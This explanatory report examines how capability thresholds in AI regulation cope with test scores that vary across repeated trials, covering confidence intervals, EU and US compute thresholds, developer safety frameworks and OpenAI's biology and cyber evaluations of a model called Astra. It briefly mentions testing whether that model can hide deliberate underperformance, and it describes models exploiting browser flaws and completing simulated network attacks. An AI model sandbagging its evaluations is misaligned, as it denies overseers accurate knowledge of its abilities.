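# Defining AI capability thresholds in regulation when results vary across repeated trials

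## Capability thresholds, repeated trials and why scores vary

A capability threshold is a stated level of an AI model's ability at which a legal or self-imposed duty begins. Once a model reaches that level, its developer may have to notify a regulator, pay for an outside assessment, guard the model's files against theft, or hold back a release. Most thresholds concern abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers estimate these abilities by giving a model tasks and counting how many it completes.

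A legal threshold for AI capability is harder to apply than an age limit, which can be checked against a birth certificate. It is more like a limit on lead in drinking water, where an inspector sees only samples, and two samples from the same tap can differ. The same model can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, yet regulators must decide whether it is above or below the threshold, and they will sometimes be wrong. If a model below the threshold tests above it, the developer carries duties that the legislature never meant for it, while the opposite error leaves the public without the intended protection.

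### The four parts of a threshold rule

Suppose a statute obliges developers to notify a regulator before they release any model that completes a certain simulated network attack at least half the time. The statute is invented, but any threshold rule has the same four parts:

- the quantity measured, here the share of attempts in which the model completes the whole attack;
- the limit, here 50%;
- the measurement protocol, meaning the full written instructions for the test: which tasks, how many attempts at each, which tools and prompts, how large a budget, and how to score the outcome;
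- the decision rule, which turns a set of results into "threshold reached" or "not reached", for instance by comparing the plain average of ten attempts with the limit.

A legislator who fixes only the limit leaves most of the outcome open, because a change in any of the other parts can move a model across it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers the protocol at length. It also warns that the way testers combine several attempts at one task changes what the test measures. An average describes typical performance, while pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a more generous measure. But the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, so it supplies no decision rule. According to the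 same document, developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must show that their evaluations are internally valid, that the results hold outside the test and that others can reproduce them. These requirements concern the quality of the measurement and do not by themselves determine whether a model with mixed results has crossed the limit.

### Three out of ten, then six out of ten

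Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show how awkward mixed results across attempts can be. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, was the first to finish the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished it in 6 of 10.

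A trial is one attempt by a model at one task, which the tester scores as success or failure. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. The observed rates here are 30% and 60%, but a regulator would like to know the true rate, the share that would succeed over an unlimited number of trials. The invented statute uses a plain average and a 50% limit, so the developer has no obligation in April and must notify in May.

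How much do ten trials reveal about the true rate? If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in ten is C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of ten. A confidence interval works backwards from that formula. It is a range that testers compute from the trials by a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 3 successes, the lower end of the exact interval is the rate at which 3 or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. That gives about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes the interval is about 26% to 88%. (These intervals, and the other statistics on the two counts below, are the report's own arithmetic and not AISI's.)

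Both intervals contain the 50% limit, so neither result shows whether the model's true success rate is above or below it. The counts alone also don't show that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two versions were equally able and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score 3 or fewer in about 17% of 10-attempt tests and 6 or more in about 38%.

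Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, it solved AISI's second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems that the earlier checkpoint could not complete. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger, though it relies partly on AISI's testing. An expert weighing this evidence would probably conclude that the model had improved, but a decision rule based only on the number of completed attacks could not take that judgement into account.

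Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on what the statute measures. In April the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts (30%), but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) across all ten. A statute that measured steps completed would have covered the model a month earlier, based on the same ten trials.

### Why the same model scores differently

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the spread in scores. The researchers tested agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three models, two sets of supporting software and two randomness settings into twelve configurations, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of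 60,000 attempts.

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so with a limit at 30%, a developer reporting a single run could have scored above or below it. Each run's score is an average over 500 tasks, which greatly reduces the noise. For ten attempts at one task with a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 16 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 points in the study. All three models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and none was a frontier model in 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for the models a threshold would target.

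Part of the spread comes from the way a language model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so in theory the output should never change. In practice it does, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process in the same batch, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues found that standard deviations at temperature zero were as large as at the usual settings, and larger for some agents. A statute therefore could not remove the problem by prescribing temperature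 zero, and the tests it required might measure a weaker model. The agent that averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature fell to 20.4% at zero.

Small differences between runs grow in long tasks, because everything the agent writes becomes part of what it reads next. In one task, a repair to the web software Django, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then began reasoning about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other about checking the source files more generally. The first run looked inside a single file, put its repair in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and found the right place. An observer could not have predicted from the first paragraph of reasoning which run would succeed.

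*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports a starker case. On a 28-point task spanning several applications, one run scored 0 and another scored 19. Scores varied most on tasks of this kind and least on simple operations in a single application, because each extra decision gives runs another chance to diverge. Thresholds matter most for the abilities that worry legislators, and these tend to involve long chains of steps, so this source of noise is likely to be greatest for them.

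Graders also make scores vary. An automated test can check a program, but testers often use a second language model to grade essays and open-ended plans. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) gave the same grader identical pairs of answers repeatedly and recorded how often its verdict on which was better flipped. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, and the rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions. In a pilot experiment, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one grader at temperature zero judge 50 pairs ten times each. The grader gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, the mean flip rate was 6.4%, and the overall winner never changed.

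*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports more reassuring figures on repetition. It compared 15 graders on two sets of questions, and each grader's individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict about 92% to 99% of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers mattered more, changing the verdict on 2% to 38% of items, depending on the grader and the question set. All three papers concern choices between two answers, and pass-or-fail marks may behave differently. Still, the pilot suggests that a grader's verdicts vary mainly on close calls. If so, an unstable grader could determine whether a model near the limit is judged to exceed it, but would have little effect on the result for a model far from the limit.

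### Repeating the runs or changing the tasks

The variation described so far arises on a fixed set of tasks, but scores also depend on which tasks the tester picks. Different but equally suitable tasks could produce a different score, even for a model whose answers never change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, the second is not reliably better, because the random choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5.

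Wang calls the variation between runs on a given question prediction noise and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. The two add up exactly:

total variance = variance of the true success rates across tasks + average variance between runs on the same task

Repeating trials reduces only one of the two sources of variance. If a tester runs N tasks K times each, the variance of the overall score is the variance between tasks plus 1/K of the variance between trials of the same task, all divided by N. Raising K can make the contribution from repeated trials arbitrarily small, but only adding tasks reduces the contribution from differences between tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) urged developers to treat test questions as a draw from a larger "question universe". It also noted that related questions, such as several about one passage of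 text, carry less information than unrelated ones. On some popular tests, accounting for this made the standard error (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) more than three times as large.

Whether a law should account for data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of test questions, depends on whether it regulates a score on specified tasks or a broader ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they have to allow for the selection of the questions. Using data from 22 models on three tests, NIST found that some pairs of models could differ significantly in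 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a statute names a task set and attaches a duty to the score on it, only variation between runs matters. If the duty attaches to an ability such as "can attack a corporate network", the tasks are a sample of that ability, and a confidence interval that ignores how they were selected is too narrow.

AISI's figures have this limitation because the interval of 7% to 65% covers only variation between runs on one simulated network, and AISI had two such simulations. Its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could raise or lower its estimates.

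Wang also finds that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. In such a comparison, a hard question lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels out. This doesn't happen when a model is measured against a fixed number, so regulators who use a fixed limit still need to worry about the choice of tasks. A rule that set its limit by the score of a reference model, an existing model tested on the same tasks, would restore some of the cancellation.

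A statute that asks only for "a sufficient number of trials" therefore risks being ambiguous. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reproduces a comment from Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, about a science test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 answers per question from a single trained model. Sanders points out that "sample size" is ambiguous in that case. Similarly, a developer told to run 1,000 trials could attempt one task 1,000 times or 1,000 tasks once each, and these would support different conclusions.

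Models with the same average score can also fail in different ways. A model that solves half of the tasks every time and the other half never scores 50%, as does one that solves every task half the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them using a measure of outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a task. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0. The second is more useful to an attacker who can retry without penalty, because it will eventually succeed at every task. It may be nearly useless to a business that needs the job done on the first attempt. A legislator has to decide whether the duty should depend on success over repeated attempts or reliability on the first.

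### Five ways of writing the rule

Legislators and developers can respond to this variation in five ways:

1. A rule can set test results aside and start the duty at a stated amount of training compute, the total calculation that goes into making a model.
2. A rule can oblige each developer to define its own capability thresholds and then hold the developer to them.
3. A regulator can fix a score and prescribe how everyone must measure it.
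4. A rule can count a capability as present once a single attempt out of many succeeds.
5. A rule can compare one end of the confidence interval, instead of the observed rate, with the limit, and so settle in advance whether the developer or the public bears the uncertainty.

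## Thresholds set on training compute instead of test results

A law can avoid relying on unstable test scores by imposing duties once training compute reaches a stated number of arithmetic operations. Two engineers who count the operations in the same training run by the same rules should get the same number, even if the finished model's test results vary between trials.

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a simple approximation for many large language models:

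training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and using the result to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which its developer can calculate before training starts.

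### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to do harm across the EU. These providers, usually the developers, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

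Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its total training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The criterion is still capability, and the compute figure serves as a proxy for it until someone produces better evidence.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", but sets no required score. The Commission interprets this as a level that rises as the best models improve. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close to them a new model must come. An unchanged model could meet the definition one year and fall short the next, whereas the 10²⁵ figure stays the same until the Commission changes it.

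The second route, designation, lets the Commission cover a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so no single score determines a designation. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

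Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. According to the Commission's web page summarising them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

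Article 51 also obliges the Commission to adjust the figure and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. It would do this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure and names no benchmarks. Bertuzzi (2025) had already reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had given lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated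 regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

### Compute and revenue in US state laws

American rules set the figure ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, signed that September. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

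New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that measured a developer's size by its spending on compute, and later amendments brought in California's two figures. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute and revenue thresholds.

The revenue threshold is meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue does not measure what a model can do, so two companies with equally capable models can have different duties. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest, whereas in California the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot change its model's classification by showing that the model performs poorly.

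A trigger based on compute or revenue does not require a number of trials or a confidence level. The California and New York acts specify neither. Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act also omit both, even though the EU's criterion is ultimately capability.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. If these relationships hold, a regulator can learn something about a model's abilities without testing it.

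The regulator can also learn a model's training compute early. Besides using the formula based on parameters and tokens, a developer can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about eleven weeks. A company that books such a cluster knows months before it has a finished model to test that it will cross the EU's threshold. A rule based on test results can't be applied until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally or storing it on poorly protected servers.

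Outsiders can also check the training compute figure. A cloud company that rents out the chips has its own records of their use and can confirm the total without seeing the model or its training data. A test result is harder for outsiders to verify because they need access to the model and have to rerun trials whose results vary.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can lower a test score by using weak prompts or cutting attempts short, without making the model it sells any less capable. Heim and Koessler argue that training with less compute generally produces a weaker model, at least when the design and training method stay the same. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold also tends to exempt small firms, though less directly than California's revenue test.

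These advantages are greatest for models whose training compute is far from the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold on any reasonable count, so there is no need to argue about sample size. By contrast, AISI's ten attempts at the simulated network attack left the tested model's true success rate very uncertain.

### Capability gained without compute

The argument is weakest in assuming that design and training method stay the same. They change constantly, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. It attributed this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the later stages of training, using a smaller base model. If Epoch AI is right, a legal threshold set between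 the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI presented as more capable.

Training-compute thresholds are especially poor at capturing improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and teaching a model to use tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of. Counting it would therefore barely change the total, even if it changed the model substantially.

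Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that stage and developers fine-tune the same model many times. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Judging by GPT-5, the EU seems right to include these later stages, because developers no longer treat them as minor steps that need little compute. But including them doesn't make total compute a reliable indicator of ability if the later stages improve a model more per operation than the main run does.

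The counting rules also leave a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must count the operations that the large model performs to generate private training data, including data later thrown away, but need not count the operations used to train the large model. A small model can therefore acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own total includes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, along with greater efficiency and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), among the developments that undermine the threshold.

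A compute threshold can also capture models it wasn't meant to cover, because it counts operations regardless of their purpose. The Commission uses an indicative figure of 10²³ training operations for the broader category of general-purpose models, but its guidelines give examples of models that exceed this figure and still don't qualify. One is trained only to play chess or video games and another only to transcribe speech, each with 10²⁴ operations. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

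### How exact a compute count is

Compute counts are estimates, but their errors differ from those of repeated trials. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumed that the chips ran at half their top speed and estimated about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If they had run at 35%, the estimate would have been 30% lower. The developer can check the actual speed in its logs, but an outsider often has to guess.

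The guidelines allow providers to use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ limit. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the limit. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and a developer on that trend would pass through this range in roughly five months.

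Under the guidelines, a provider is to notify if its estimate meets the threshold, with no allowance for error in either direction. The provider therefore compares its best single estimate with the limit, much like the plain average in the invented statute on network attacks. However, an auditor can later settle a dispute about compute by checking the training logs, which reduces the error to almost nothing provided that everyone agrees on what to count. Testers have no such record of a model's true success rate and can only narrow the range by running more trials.

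### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and a cruder one of risk, so they argue that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's notice and oblige the developer to investigate the risks. The results of that investigation, including capability tests, should determine which safeguards the developer needs. In their view, a law may require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

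Many specialists seem to agree that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports wide agreement on this among 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, who were surveyed in autumn 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should have. Some valued them for being easy to measure, while others thought them easy to game and quick to go out of date. The survey is two years old, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may have encouraged respondents to treat thresholds as desirable.

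The filter argument is strong for models that the threshold catches unnecessarily, because tests can clear them after their developers spend some time and money on notices and testing. It is much weaker for a capable model trained with little compute, because that model never reaches the second stage. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to find out about it through its own inquiries or an alert from its independent scientific advisers. California relies instead on its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, but a new definition comes too late for a model already in use.

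It is also unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, since models then need less compute to reach the same ability. Heim and Koessler point out reasons to raise it too, for example if models just above it prove fairly harmless, or if falling compute prices bring many small firms into scope. Bertuzzi reported in April that the EU's figure is based on technology about two and a half years old. If training compute has kept growing fourfold a year, it has multiplied by 32 in that time, and many models above 10²⁵ operations are now well behind the most advanced. Under Article 3(64), that gives their providers a reason to contest the classification.

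### Test results return when a provider objects

Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can do so by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and it should include the benchmark results it has, or forecasts if training is unfinished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as a reason to deny that the risk exists. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10²⁵.

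Suppose a provider whose model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train gives it ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. It succeeds three times, while the best model on record has succeeded six times out of ten. These results don't support the provider's argument that its model is half as good as the leader and therefore not among the most advanced. As with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, ten attempts each are too few to show that one model is better. With 100 attempts each at the same success rates, the provider would have a serious argument, because chance would produce such a gap between equally capable models less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

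The guidelines don't require a minimum number of attempts, a confidence interval, or the same test conditions for the provider's model and the models it is compared with. A provider could run a benchmark several times and submit the lowest score, which in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues could be several points below the highest. The recorded scores for the leading models may instead be too high, because companies advertising a model have an incentive to publish a good run. Forecasts add further error because the provider is predicting a score that nobody has yet observed.

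The EU's rules assign the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Above the compute limit, the burden falls on the provider, and the European Commission will ask whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the matter and lapse only if it accepts the arguments. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Below the limit, the Commission has to make the case for designation under Annex XIII. If two models produced identical, inconclusive test results, one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore stay in the class while one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ stayed out.

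## Thresholds that developers define under a legal duty

A compute threshold can decide which developers fall under a law, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a finished model is or which safeguards it needs. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have largely left those questions to developers. Each developer must write down the capability levels at which it will add safeguards, explain how it tests for them, and follow what it has written. The regulator checks the developer's reasoning and conduct but does not set the capability thresholds.

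AISI's ten attempts at the simulated network attack show why a legislator might let developers define their own thresholds. To put a threshold in a statute, legislators have to decide in advance what three successes out of ten will mean. A developer's own experts can read the seven failed attempts, see how close the model came, and run other tests before deciding. The drawback is that they already know the result when they decide what it means.

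### Risk tiers and the safety margin in the EU code

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the duty most fully. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers of models with systemic risk can use adherence to the Code as evidence that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, but this evidence is not conclusive.

Signatories must adopt a framework that sets tiers for each systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, each tier must be measurable and describe a level of model capability, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The last condition keeps signatories from running out of thresholds as their models improve. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human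 control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The provider then sets and justifies acceptance criteria, which are its rules for deciding from the tiers whether the risks are acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

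When applying the criteria, the provider must leave an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. This is a looser version of the guard band, the margin that engineers leave between a legal limit and the value they use for a decision, and the Code gives no number or formula for it. Suppose two providers each place a tier at a 50% success rate on AISI's network attack. One treats any observed rate of 30% or more as reaching the tier, and the other starts at 45%. A model that succeeds in 30% of its trials would reach the tier at the first provider but not at the second, and both could defend their margins as appropriate.

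An appendix on model evaluations sets the standard for the tests, and the glossary lists ways of meeting it. For internal validity, these include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real difference), and repeated runs under different conditions. These are examples, so a provider can choose among them and decides for itself how large a sample is enough. The appendix is more exact about testing time, giving 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also requires computing budgets that allow for re-runs, and enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the provider can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to one already assessed.

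By the time of release, the provider sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margins, and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must contain all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to question a safety margin that outsiders never see.

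### The framework duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires less detail but more public disclosure. A developer that exceeds the law's compute and revenue cutoffs must write, follow and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments.

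Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require the framework's thresholds to be measurable, and it has no counterpart to the EU's safety margin. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will impose a very similar framework duty.

### Three company frameworks

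OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks before any of these laws required one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

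Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a similar distinction. Its first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and its second, CB-2, concerns help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework pairs them with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. This is one way to build in the kind of margin that the EU code requires.

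All three companies define their thresholds in words, so someone has to judge how strong a test score is as evidence of whether a model meets the definition. OpenAI did this in two very different ways in its decisions on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

### Astra's biology tests, step by step

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold in biology. All concern laboratory work, because OpenAI believes hands-on know-how is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform.

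| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could extract. The resulting estimate is deliberately high. Astra passed three of the four tests with this adjustment and would have passed two without it, because it refused so many of the tacit-knowledge questions.

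Sampling error makes the number of passes uncertain. If the 60 tacit-knowledge questions are a sample of a wider ability, the adjusted score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%, which just includes the 80% threshold. For the test that Astra failed, the adjusted interval is about 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. OpenAI did not report these intervals; they were calculated from the published scores with the exact method used earlier for AISI's ten attempts. The virology result is a clear pass, since even the unadjusted score is almost 25 points above the threshold.

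The thresholds also have sampling error. For three of the tests, OpenAI aimed to set the threshold at the 80th percentile of expert scores. It recruited 12 experts for the test on unpublished protocols, so the 36.4% threshold probably depends on the scores of one or two people. For virology, it took the 78th percentile score among 36 experts, 30.8%, and rounded it up.

OpenAI's written account of the four tests gives neither the number of times Astra answered each question nor confidence intervals for the scores. In the same document, OpenAI reports three samples per question and 95% intervals for a test of whether Astra can hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's framework does not make the biology decision depend on this information.

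OpenAI concluded from these results that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It did not present passing three out of four tests as a rule. It noted that two of the three tests Astra passed might be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It also noted that further laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion.

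OpenAI used another four tests for the Critical threshold, in which models predict the results of biological experiments. Astra crossed none of the indicative thresholds. It came closest on a test about packaging viral vectors, where the rank correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600. It was further away on the three new tests. On a test of cell entry, for instance, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described each choice as difficult. It also ran these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not explain a low score. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology.

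Anthropic similarly judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Each company put its model above a threshold for known weapons and below one for novel weapons. But no law requires the companies to use the same tests or cut-offs, so one cannot tell from the labels alone whether the two models are equally capable.

### From "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, because of new test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra without that qualification as the company's first Critical model.

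A model reaches this level in OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and graders check 16 stages along the way. Astra made five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI counted a stage if any attempt reached it. A single attempt that could run arbitrary code earned full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%. This generous scoring is suited to finding out what the model can do at all, but it doesn't show how often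 a single attempt works.

OpenAI also doubted the score because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different historical flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

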